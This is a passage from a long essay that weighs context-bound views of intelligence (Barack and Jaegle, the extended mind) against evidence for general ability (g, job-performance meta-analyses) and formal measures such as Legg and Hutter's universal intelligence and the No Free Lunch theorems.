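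In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard US Navy ships. To find a ship's position near land, some crew members sight landmarks and report their bearings, another writes them down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is roughly where the lines cross. Hutchins attributed the computation to the whole arrangement of people and instruments. The tools also change what each person has to do. The chart turns a geometry problem into drawing lines, and the nautical slide rule, which Clark and Chalmers cite from Hutchins, turns arithmetic into lining up scales.

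A written trigonometry test could therefore be a poor guide to how well someone navigates on the bridge. Hutchins's work with real sailors shows how much skilled performance can depend on equipment. But a sailor who has learned to read charts can use that skill on another ship that has charts, so the skill may still be the sailor's own.

### Is carbon dioxide part of the plant?

A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, and Barack and Jaegle regard this example as a profound problem for their view. They admit their test cannot solve it, because the test picks out everything a system needs without separating the system's parts from its outside supports.

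Barack and Jaegle therefore add a specificity condition. Something in the setting belongs to the system for a given type of task only if the agent needs it for that type of task and not for other types. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do mathematics, so oxygen is an outside support. The agent is also present in every task, but they exempt it because the question is which parts of the setting to add to an agent already chosen.

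The condition gives a sensible result for Otto's oxygen but a much worse one for the plant. A plant uses carbon dioxide for photosynthesis, but does not need a fresh supply to draw up water or bend towards the light. If these count as separate types of task, carbon dioxide is specific to producing oxygen and so becomes part of the system, which is the conclusion the condition was meant to avoid. Barack and Jaegle could describe the plant's tasks more broadly, so that everything it does depends on the gas in the long run. But they admit that nobody has a settled way of counting tasks, and in this case the system's boundary depends on how they are counted.

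The specificity condition also conflicts with Clark and Chalmers' account of Otto. They count his notebook as part of his mind because he uses it for nearly everything. The condition excludes the notebook from the system because it is present across types of task, but would include a notebook he used only for finding museums. Language would be excluded too, since people use it for almost every intellectual task, yet Barack and Jaegle list it as part of a human being's context.

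Barack and Jaegle do not claim that their two conditions work in every case, and a vague boundary does not necessarily defeat their account, since mountains have vague boundaries too. But the condition gives the wrong answer about the plant, the example that made it necessary. Without a better rule, the argument does not show that a setting is part of what is intelligent just because the agent needs it.

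### Could the ability still be the individual's?

At least three accounts can explain Notto's navigation while treating the ability as a property of Notto himself. Lewis holds that a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties and the laws of nature. On this view, Notto is always disposed to find the museum quickly if he is in Manhattan with his notebook, and losing the notebook only prevents him from displaying this disposition.

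The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick has argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can gain or lose them without itself changing. A key, for example, loses its power to open a certain door when somebody changes the lock. Similarly, Notto could have the ability to navigate while he has his notebook and lose that ability when the notebook disappears. The ability depends on his surroundings, but it still belongs to him, just as the power to open the door belongs to the key.

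*Extended X* also ascribes the disposition to one thing, but allows part of the mechanism behind it to lie outside that thing. On this view, Notto is the one who can navigate, and the notebook is part of how he does it.

| View | Who can navigate? | What happens when the notebook disappears? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic disposition | Notto | He keeps the ability but cannot show it. |
| Extrinsic disposition | Notto | He loses the ability without changing in himself. |
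| Extended mechanism | Notto | He loses part of the mechanism that he navigates with. |
| Agent-in-context | Notto with his notebook in Manhattan | The system that had the ability no longer exists. |

On all four views, Notto will be slower without his notebook, so watching him walk around Manhattan cannot show which view is right. Lewis discusses a similar choice. We can say that a yellow disc is disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in him, that he is disposed to have that sensation when he sees the disc, or that the two together are disposed to produce it when they meet. In straightforward cases, he says, "it does not matter which we say". Barack and Jaegle come close to agreeing when they say they would not mind if someone used "agent" for the whole agent-in-context.

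When the parts of a system are recombined, a description of the old system helps predict performance only if it also describes the parts. If Notto gets a phone, for example, or Wotto finds Notto's notebook, we need to know what each man brings and how well he can use the new tool. This is a good reason to keep individual abilities in the account, even if some of them depend on the surroundings. Barack and Jaegle already do this for the circuit, where the battery, wire and socket each have their own dispositions.

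### Causal support and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the extended mind by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering, on Clark's behalf, that it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that people notice that an object causally affects someone's thinking and conclude that it is part of the thinking. They call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa adds that philosophers widely recognise the simplest arguments of this kind as fallacious but continue to use them.

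Barack and Jaegle's treatment of Notto looks like one of these simple arguments. They observe that he navigates as badly as Otto when someone takes away his notebook, and infer that the notebook is part of the system that navigates. But losing a tool would worsen his performance whether the tool was part of the system or only supported it.

Barack and Jaegle have a defence against Adams and Aizawa that Clark and Chalmers lack. Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not derive from anything else. The words in a notebook mean something only because people use them in certain ways, so by this standard the notebook does not think. Barack and Jaegle claim only that the notebook belongs to a system that performs a task, and it can do so without thinking, just as a wire can belong to a circuit without producing current.

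This defence depends on Barack and Jaegle's thin definition of intelligence, which treats it as nothing more than performing a task well. Adams and Aizawa could accept that Notto and his notebook form a system that finds museums, and still say that all the intelligence in it is Notto's. Barack and Jaegle would then have to defend their definition, but they start from it and argue for it only briefly.

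Another reply changes the idea of constitution. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* proposes that one thing can constitute another over time, and applies this to systems whose parts continually affect one another. This account might fit a navigator who draws a line on a chart, looks at the result and then takes another bearing. It fits Otto's streets less well, because they guide him but do not change in response to what he does.

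### When is it still the same setting?

If the setting is part of what is intelligent, any change in the setting might create a new intelligent system. Notto in the morning and Notto in the evening would then be different systems, and nobody could compare them or learn anything about one from the other.

Barack and Jaegle distinguish features of a setting that can vary without creating a new agent-in-context from those that cannot. They draw an analogy with fitting a line to data. In the equation *y* = *mx* + *b*, changing either parameter, the slope *m* or the intercept *b*, gives a different line, while changing the variable *x* only gives another point on the same line.

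Suppose Notto reaches the museum within an hour on 90% of mornings and 80% of evenings. If the time of day is a variable, there is one system, which succeeds 85% of the time over equal numbers of mornings and evenings. Making the time of day a parameter instead gives two systems, with success rates of 90% and 80%.

The analogy shows that the view still allows comparison. But Barack and Jaegle decline to say which features are variables and which are parameters, and they accept that their view is compatible with treating every feature as a parameter. Whoever makes the comparison must therefore decide. A believer in individual ability could go to the other extreme and treat everything outside Notto, including the notebook and the city, as variables. Notto's average score over many settings would then be a score for Notto himself. To rule this out, Barack and Jaegle have to fall back on the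 autofink test and the specificity condition.

### Fred, George and the three conclusions

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is context-bound, because it cannot be separated from the setting, and task-particular, because a change of setting can change the task. For example, a mathematics exam with a calculator calls for different mental operations from the same exam without one. They also conclude that intelligence is incommensurable, because any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context.

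They illustrate the dependence on context with two imaginary toolmakers. Fred is a master of Mousterian stone tools, which people made tens of thousands of years ago. He served a long apprenticeship and invented new ways to make axes. George lives in the year 3000 and makes tools by pushing a few buttons in an automated factory. George's tools are far better than Fred's, and George would also do better on a modern intelligence test, but he would do badly on a test of the skills people needed in Fred's world.

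Barack and Jaegle argue that Fred's success does not show that he is cleverer than George or would outdo him if both grew up in George's world. His success also depended on a family that could get him an apprenticeship, his willingness to submit to authority for years and fine control of his hands. Some of his traits, such as a knack for selling, might help him in the year 3000, and others might not.

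The story is a good warning against inferring a person's general potential from success in one place. But it is invented, so it cannot show how often people who do well in one setting would do badly in another. George's case also raises a problem for Barack and Jaegle's account. His factory keeps making tools when he isn't paying attention, though less efficiently. If the standard of success is modest, the smallest system disposed to make tools is the factory without him. He stays in the system only because Barack and Jaegle have already chosen him as the agent.

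Their claim about incommensurability is weaker than the word suggests, since they still allow comparisons under a stated rule. They deny that an expert who does reasonably well on many tasks is simply more or less intelligent than a genius who excels under a few conditions and fails elsewhere. Someone who thinks abilities belong entirely to individuals could agree, so this conclusion does not depend on where intelligence is located.

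### What this means for "general" AI

Barack and Jaegle conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible in the strict sense, because there is no such thing as performing tasks in general. They consider the objection that someone might build an AI system that is better than the smartest human at every task people now do. They answer that the system would change the setting in which people live and work by becoming part of it, so it would be unfair to compare the system with people cut off from that new setting.

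People with access to such a system might do much more than people do now, but this would not show that the system was worse at any of the original tasks or that it lacked broad ability. The argument counts against the possibility of a system that can do anything in any setting, but it does not limit how many human tasks an AI system could do, or in how many ordinary workplaces. Barack and Jaegle agree that research on agents with many skills is worthwhile.

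Barack and Jaegle point out that when researchers rank AI agents by their average score on a set of tasks meant to measure progress towards AGI, they have in effect defined one large task, which is to get the highest average under the conditions of the experiment. Researchers who want to know how an agent would do in a human environment have to make the tasks and conditions resemble that environment. Barack and Jaegle also advise developers to improve the context as well as the algorithm, since both affect what a system can do.

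They say the same about g, which they think measures a disposition to do well on intelligence tests in classroom-like settings. They accept that test scores may be connected with performance elsewhere, but insist that the connection is empirical and never necessary. A defender of g can agree, since Spearman's claim was always empirical. Whether people carry a general ability from one setting to another then depends on how strong those connections are, and no argument about dispositions can settle that.

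## The case for a general ability that individuals carry between settings

The case for a general ability requires evidence that the same people tend to do well when the tasks and surroundings change. Proponents start with correlations between mental tests, then ask whether the pattern holds in other countries and whether the scores predict how people do outside the testing room.

### How psychologists derive g

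Spearman first found the correlations behind g in children's school grades, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains. Invented numbers make the next step easier to follow. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and the scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Block patterns | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | .56 | .48 | .40 |
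| Block patterns | .56 | – | .42 | .35 |
| Arithmetic | .48 | .42 | – | .30 |
| Digit memory | .40 | .35 | .30 | – |

If the tests correlate only because they all depend on one unobserved quantity, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with that quantity. The square of vocabulary's loading is then its correlation with block patterns times its correlation with arithmetic, divided by the correlation between block patterns and arithmetic. This gives .56 × .48 ÷ .42 = .64, so the loading is .80. Using digit memory instead of arithmetic gives the same result (.56 × .40 ÷ .35 = .64), which is a sign that one factor is enough to explain the correlations. The loadings for block patterns, arithmetic and digit memory are .70, .60 and .50.

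The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. In this example, the four shares average about 44%. For real tests, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g usually accounts for 40–60%. Real tables never fit this neatly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table.

Real tests also form clusters. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with each other more strongly than one general factor can explain. Researchers extract a factor for each cluster and repeat the procedure on the correlations between those factors. Carroll's model, built this way, has three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and g at the top.

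When all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis will nearly always produce a general factor, so finding one adds little to the discovery that the correlations are positive. But they didn't have to be positive, since the mathematics doesn't guarantee that people with large vocabularies will also tend to be good at copying block patterns.

### Does g appear outside Western countries?

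Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, searched for existing test data from non-Western, non-industrialised countries and found 97 samples with 52,340 people. The analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. It produced several in the other 26, but in 23 of these the factors correlated in a way that yielded one general factor above them. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variation, much as in Western samples.

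In 2019 notes on Hypothesis, a website where readers annotate documents, Warne points out that some of the data came from researchers who doubt the importance of g, including Sternberg. Their data also produced g, with three ambiguous exceptions. This makes it less likely that believers in g got the result by choosing tests that favored it.

The data were uneven, however. Half the samples had 170 people or fewer, and most consisted mainly of children and teenagers. The strongest first factor, at 86.3%, came from just four tests, three of them written and verbal. Warne also stresses that nobody can use the results to rank countries by ability, since a test may work differently in each. The study did not examine whether g predicts success in these countries, which Warne described as a subject for future research in a news release from his university, UVU.

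The result also depends on which skills researchers test. Sternberg and Grigorenko found that among children in Usenge, skill with herbal remedies was uncorrelated with abstract reasoning and, as Curry reports, negatively correlated with English vocabulary. A defender of g can reply that both vocabulary and remedies have to be learned, and that time spent on one leaves less for the other. This may well explain the negative correlation, but it also means that a person's scores partly reflect how they have spent their time.

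### What the scores predict

IQ predicts both school grades and reading skill. In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) put the correlation between IQ and reading at .6 to .7. Reading comprehension correlates about as strongly with non-verbal IQ as with verbal IQ, so the verbal content of IQ tests does not fully explain the correlation.

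If the tests are predictive because they measure g, tests with higher g loadings should predict better. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that this is generally true of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, when the outcome is grades or class rank. It also argues that narrower abilities have predictive value. For example, spatial ability helps predict performance in the visual arts and hard sciences.

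In 1997 Gottfredson extended the argument to everyday life, linking IQ to people's odds of coping with banking, maps, timetables and official forms. In *g Theory*, Gottfredson (2018) compares high g to a tailwind that is weak in some areas of life and strong in others. She thinks it helps most when people have to get something done correctly, process complex information and work independently. High g may make less difference, for example, to a clerk who can ask a colleague for help. So even in Gottfredson's theory, the usefulness of g depends on the setting, although g itself does not.

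A small advantage on single tasks can also add up across many. Suppose a test score correlates only .30 with performance on each of ten tasks, and the tasks correlate .20 with each other. The score will then correlate about .57 with a person's average on all ten, because luck and task-specific skills partly cancel out. This is the best reason to believe in general ability even though it predicts most single performances poorly. The argument depends on the tasks correlating with the test and with each other, which researchers have to check for tasks unlike those at school.

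Outside testing, people rarely all do the same tasks. *g, Jobs, and Life* points out that people choose some of the "subtests" they take in life, such as working as a teacher or a plumber, and tend to avoid those that are too easy or too hard for them. This makes differences in ability harder to see.

Gottfredson accepts that prediction alone does not prove that what IQ tests measure causes the outcomes. She therefore studied jobs as well as people, and found that the demands of jobs differ mainly in the complexity of the mental work. Average IQ is also higher in more prestigious occupations. This fits her view that g affects how well people work, though Curry's point about selection by test scores applies here too.

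### How well do ability tests predict job performance?

For more than twenty years, the usual estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined where this number came from. In studies of a US government test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, the average correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings was .28 in jobs of medium complexity. Hunter then made two corrections to this average.

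One correction was for error in the ratings. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and such errors weaken the correlation between ratings and test scores. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings correlate at .60 and divided the observed correlation of .28 by the square root of .60, which gives .36. Most researchers in the field accept this step.

The disputed correction is for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its workers will have similar scores, and the test will seem to predict little about their performance even if it would separate good applicants from bad ones. Hunter estimated that scores were 1.5 times as spread out among applicants as among workers, and correcting for this raised the correlation from .36 to .51.

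Sackett and colleagues object that about 80% of such studies test people who already have the job and were hired another way, such as by interview. A company that hires the top half of applicants on the test itself reduces the spread of scores to 60% of what it was. If it instead hires by a method that correlates .50 with the test, the spread stays at 90% or more unless it takes fewer than about one applicant in ten. Hunter's estimate would require a correlation of at least .80 between the test and the earlier hiring method. Sackett and colleagues thought this implausible and dropped the correction. With further American data and studies from Europe, including Britain, their estimate was .31.

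In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an even lower average correlation from 113 studies done this century, .16 before correction and .23 after it. They suggest that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so employers also judge them on cooperation.

These differences affect how often the applicant with the higher score turns out to be the better worker. For two randomly chosen applicants, if test scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, this happens about 67% of the time with a correlation of .51, 60% with .31 and 57% with .23, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

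The revision also changed how ability tests compare with other ways of choosing workers:

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Level exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
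| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that range restriction can matter even in studies of current workers. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for cases where the old hiring method correlated above .70 with the test and the employer hired at most one applicant in ten, which they think was rare. Critics have also objected that the new estimate does not control for job complexity. But including only medium-complexity jobs would raise it from .31 to just .36, so most of the gap between .31 and .51 depends on range restriction. The lower estimate is more convincing unless critics can show that the employers in these studies hired in the way the correction behind .51 assumes.

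General ability may still be important despite the lower estimate. Supervisors' ratings reflect effort and helpfulness as well as skill. Sackett and colleagues still regard ability tests as the best available predictor of how people do in training, though they note that nobody had rechecked that evidence for the same overcorrection. Work samples and job knowledge tests are also of little use for applicants who have not yet learned the job.

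But the revision does support testing people on the work they will actually do, since the methods that now predict performance best are specific to particular jobs. Sackett and colleagues also calculated the effect of dropping the ability test from a combination of six selection methods. This lowers the combined correlation with performance from .66 to .46 on the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 on the new ones.

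### Is practical intelligence a separate ability?

Sternberg argued that IQ tests miss a practical intelligence that matters at least as much as academic ability for success at work and in life. Much of the evidence came from tests of tacit knowledge, which is what people learn about getting on in a job from experience rather than teaching. In a typical question, people read about a problem at work and rate several possible responses. They score well if their ratings resemble those of successful people in that job. The US Army paid for some of this research, including *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002).

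In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, Gottfredson (2003) reviewed the book in which Sternberg and colleagues set out their case for practical intelligence. She argued that the theory looks plausible only if one ignores much contrary evidence, and that selective reporting made the results seem stronger than they were. The research on tacit knowledge consisted of a few studies in five occupations, which is not much evidence for an ability as general as g.

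Scores on tacit-knowledge tests also correlate with g, perhaps because people with higher g learn the unwritten rules of a job faster, which would make tacit knowledge partly a product of g. Range restriction can lower this correlation too. Among students at a university that selects on test scores, a low correlation between tacit knowledge and IQ may show only that their IQs are similar.

Gottfredson also rejected the argument based on what different communities call intelligent, because ordinary people's beliefs can suggest theories of intelligence but cannot confirm them. Warne and Burningham make the same point by saying that widespread belief in elves is not evidence that elves exist. The objection does not apply to Curry, because he is trying to explain those everyday judgments.

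Sternberg's reply, in the same issue of the journal *Intelligence*, defended the whole research programme behind his theory, which also covers analytical and creative abilities. But support for the rest of the theory does not fill the gap that Gottfredson identified. To show that practical intelligence is general, researchers would have to find that people who quickly learn the unwritten rules of one job also do so in quite different jobs, beyond what g predicts. Later research with three new tacit-knowledge tests did find a common factor that overlapped with general intelligence but was not identical to it.

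A more modest claim is that IQ scores leave out a lot of what people need to know at work. This is much easier to defend, and the figures for job knowledge tests support it. But neither claim makes ability relative to a setting. If Sternberg is right about practical intelligence, people carry two general abilities between settings instead of one.

### Other explanations for the same correlations

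In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they share basic processes. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent and equally important processes, and each test uses a random selection of them: vocabulary uses 64, block patterns 49, arithmetic 36 and digit memory 25. On average, vocabulary and block patterns will share about 31 processes. Dividing this by the square root of 64 × 49, which is 56, gives a correlation of .56. The other five correlations also match those in the table of four tests, even though people in this example are simply good at some processes and bad at others.

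Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is a more recent version of this idea. On their view, each test uses some processes specific to that type of task, such as handling words or shapes, and some executive processes, which control attention and keep track of goals. Different tests often use the same executive processes, so someone who is weak in these will struggle on many tests, however good they are with words or shapes.

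Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to follow an arithmetic lesson, and a child who reasons well finds it easier to guess what new words mean. Suppose two abilities would reach levels *a* and *b* if they developed alone, and that *a* and *b* vary equally between people and are uncorrelated. Now suppose each ability also gains 30% of the final level of the other:

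*x* = *a* + 0.3*y*  and  *y* = *b* + 0.3*x*

In the solution to these equations, *x* is proportional to *a* + 0.3*b*, and *y* to *b* + 0.3*a*. The correlation between *x* and *y* is then 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or about .55, even though the two abilities started out unrelated.

The genetic evidence is compatible with mutualism as well as with a single cause. *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports that genetic correlations between different mental abilities are above .50 and often close to 1, so the genes that affect one ability tend to affect the others. This would also happen under mutualism, because a gene that directly improved only vocabulary would end up improving arithmetic as well. Gottfredson attributes g to a very large number of genes with tiny effects and regards it as an emergent property of the whole brain, so she does not treat it as a single mechanism either.

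*Illusory Essences* warns against explaining such patterns by an inner essence and overlooking people's surroundings. In data from 2.5 million people, the difference in spatial ability between men and women varied widely between countries and was related to gender inequality, perhaps because women in some countries get less practice navigating, for example by driving. Researchers had repeatedly found the difference in American and British samples, and could easily have taken it for a fixed fact about human beings.

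Thomson's model, process overlap and mutualism all place the processes or abilities inside the person, who takes them to the market stall as well as the classroom. These models matter because they change what to expect in unfamiliar settings. If a single ability drives performance, it should help with any demanding mental task. If the correlations come from overlap, test scores will predict performance on a new task only to the extent that the task uses the same processes. The common factor in AI models' benchmark scores may also come from overlap, so it may not predict performance on tasks that use different processes.

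### Did general intelligence evolve to deal with new problems?

Psychologists have often defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) quote one such definition from a 1937 book on aptitude testing. Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that natural selection could produce such an ability. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that complex adaptations evolve only in response to conditions that recur over many generations. They conclude that the mind consists mostly of specialised mechanisms, or modules, for problems such as choosing a mate or spotting cheats.

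Chiappe and MacDonald accept that people have many modules, but argue that humans also had to cope with constant change. During the ice ages, the climate sometimes switched between glacial and warm conditions within decades. Animals that could work out what to do in new conditions would have had an advantage over those that could only repeat what had worked before.

One difficulty is that a purely general problem-solver would not know which problems to solve, or when it had solved them. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that evolution supplied the goals but did not fix the methods. A child looks for food because it is hungry and stops when the hunger goes away, but it can get food by crying, copying others or making a plan.

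Proponents of a general ability also find signs of general problem-solving in other animals. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens worked out how to pull up the string with their beaks and hold each loop with a foot. They did this soon after first seeing the problem, without lengthy trial and error, and left the string alone if it had a rock on the end. In one experiment with rats, a single factor accounted for 34% of the variation on five tests.

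In people, Chiappe and MacDonald connect g with working memory, especially the control of attention. For example, scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, correlate .77 with performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. The tasks use different materials, but both require people to keep track of several goals at once. The influence of g fades as people practise a task, provided the task stays much the same. General ability may therefore matter most while people are learning, which fits how well it predicts performance in schools and training.

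The findings about working memory are good evidence that people have mechanisms they can use on many kinds of problem. They do not show that there is only one such mechanism, or that a single mechanism explains most of the differences between people. The findings fit process overlap theory just as well, because it also includes executive processes that serve many tasks.

Chiappe and MacDonald also associate g with decontextualisation, which means setting aside the details of a situation to find a rule that applies elsewhere. For instance, people with higher g are better at judging whether an argument is logical when they disbelieve its conclusion. Decontextualisation could explain how someone carries a skill from one setting to another. But as Chiappe and MacDonald note, quoting the psychologist Arthur Jensen, pupils practise it in almost every school subject. Schooling also raises IQ scores,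 so part of what looks like an ability independent of setting may come from years spent in school.

### What a contextualist can accept

A contextualist can accept that mental test scores correlate, that they predict performance elsewhere and that people carry mechanisms such as working memory between settings. Even Carroll's definition of ability, which Gottfredson adopts, refers to the difficulty of the tasks a person can manage within "a defined class of tasks" when conditions seem favourable. Someone has to choose the class and decide which conditions are favourable. But a person's performance in one setting is still some evidence of how they will perform in another.

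Curry has to deny only that a high g score makes someone intelligent by every community's standards, which is consistent with the evidence about prediction. Barack and Jaegle have to deny more, because on their account people can contribute working memory to an agent-in-context, much as a battery contributes current to a circuit, but that contribution is not itself intelligent. Their position becomes less attractive the better test scores predict performance in very different settings, because it is simpler to say that the person is intelligent and that some settings help more than others.

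Their best reply is that schools, offices and testing rooms resemble each other, so the same people do well in all of them. If so, test scores should predict less as settings become less like school. The drop from .50 for grades to between .16 and .28 for supervisors' ratings, before any correction, fits this explanation. But ratings are noisy, and workers in a single job usually differ less in ability than pupils in a school, so some drop would occur even if general ability mattered equally in both places.

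## Formal measures of intelligence across many environments

Schools, offices and testing rooms may be too alike to show whether an ability is general. One response is to score agents in every possible setting and add up the results. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed the best-known version of this idea. Their definition still involves choices about which settings matter most.

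### Legg and Hutter's formula

After reviewing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals in many different environments. To make this precise, they describe any task as an exchange of signals in which the agent acts and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In their Two Coins Game, for example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the result and wins a dollar if the guess was right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

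An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment.
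- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the weighted results over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

The environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Test makers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

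IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low under this formula. It is excellent at chess, but chess is complex enough to have little weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. A crude learning program that mostly repeats whatever has worked before scores higher. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for information from human senses. They suggest that people might not score especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

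Legg and Hutter's measure expresses the standard view of intelligence mathematically. The score describes the agent itself, covers every setting and puts all agents on one scale, so it relies on all three assumptions that Barack and Jaegle reject. Ordinary tests also reflect their makers' culture and values. Legg and Hutter wanted to remove that influence, so they based the weights on computation.

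Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence can't be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) later proposed a way to estimate the score.

### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program for chess might take one line in a language with a built-in chess command and thousands of lines in another. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, the particular idealised computer that runs the programs.

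Suppose there are only two environments. On one machine, their shortest programs are 1 bit and 3 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
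| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.55 |

Agent A leads if the program for environment 1 is even one bit shorter than the program for environment 2. Otherwise, agent B leads. Similarly, the order of the two children depended on how much weight the written test got.

Any of these machines can imitate any other by running a translation program first, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when the goal is to measure the complexity of a very long file. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

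In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be and call the measure "entirely subjective". They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They imagine an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it is any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

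They also describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and the proofs do not show that two ordinary machines would rank real AI systems differently. But nobody has found a principled way to choose the right machine. One proposal would allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with a short translator, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

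Leike and Hutter also prove that when every computable environment counts, no agent beats another in all of them, because for any agent some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. Including every environment therefore makes the choice of weights more important, since no agent is better than another under every choice.

The formula also covers a narrower range of settings than it seems to. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. A hundred bits is about the length of twelve typed characters. A realistic simulation of a market stall would need far more, so an agent's skill in that environment would barely affect its score.

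These results show that the overall score is relative to a choice of weights, much as everyday judgments of intelligence are relative to a judge in Curry's account. They do not support Barack and Jaegle's claim about where intelligence is located, because agent A still earns 1.0 in environment 1 on any reference machine, and the skill behind that score may lie entirely within the agent.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

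In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published their "No Free Lunch" theorems. Roughly, these state that no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin three times, and a player sees the first two tosses and has to guess the third. There are eight possible results. Either heads or tails can follow each pair of first tosses, so any rule for guessing, such as "same as last time" or "different from last time", is right in exactly four of the eight cases.

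This result depends on counting all eight cases equally. Suppose three heads in a row and three tails in a row each come up three times as often as any other sequence. Then "same as last time" is right 8 times out of 12, and "different from last time" 4 times out of 12. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, argues that the theorems do not apply to real problems because they require every problem to be about as likely as its opposite, whereas real problems come from physical laws and living things, which produce patterns. Legg and Hutter make a similar reply to critics who think the theorems rule out universal intelligence, since their measure gives more weight to simple environments.

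Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that no system could be good at everything computable. They restate this in terms of resources, saying that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorems hold however much energy a method uses. The resource argument also assumes that tasks compete for resources, but Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they have a common structure.

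The No Free Lunch theorems show that no agent can be good at all conceivable problems. But the same arithmetic and physical laws apply in classrooms and market stalls, so an agent that had learned them could do well in both. The theorems don't establish how much the settings people care about have in common.

### Environments that contain other agents

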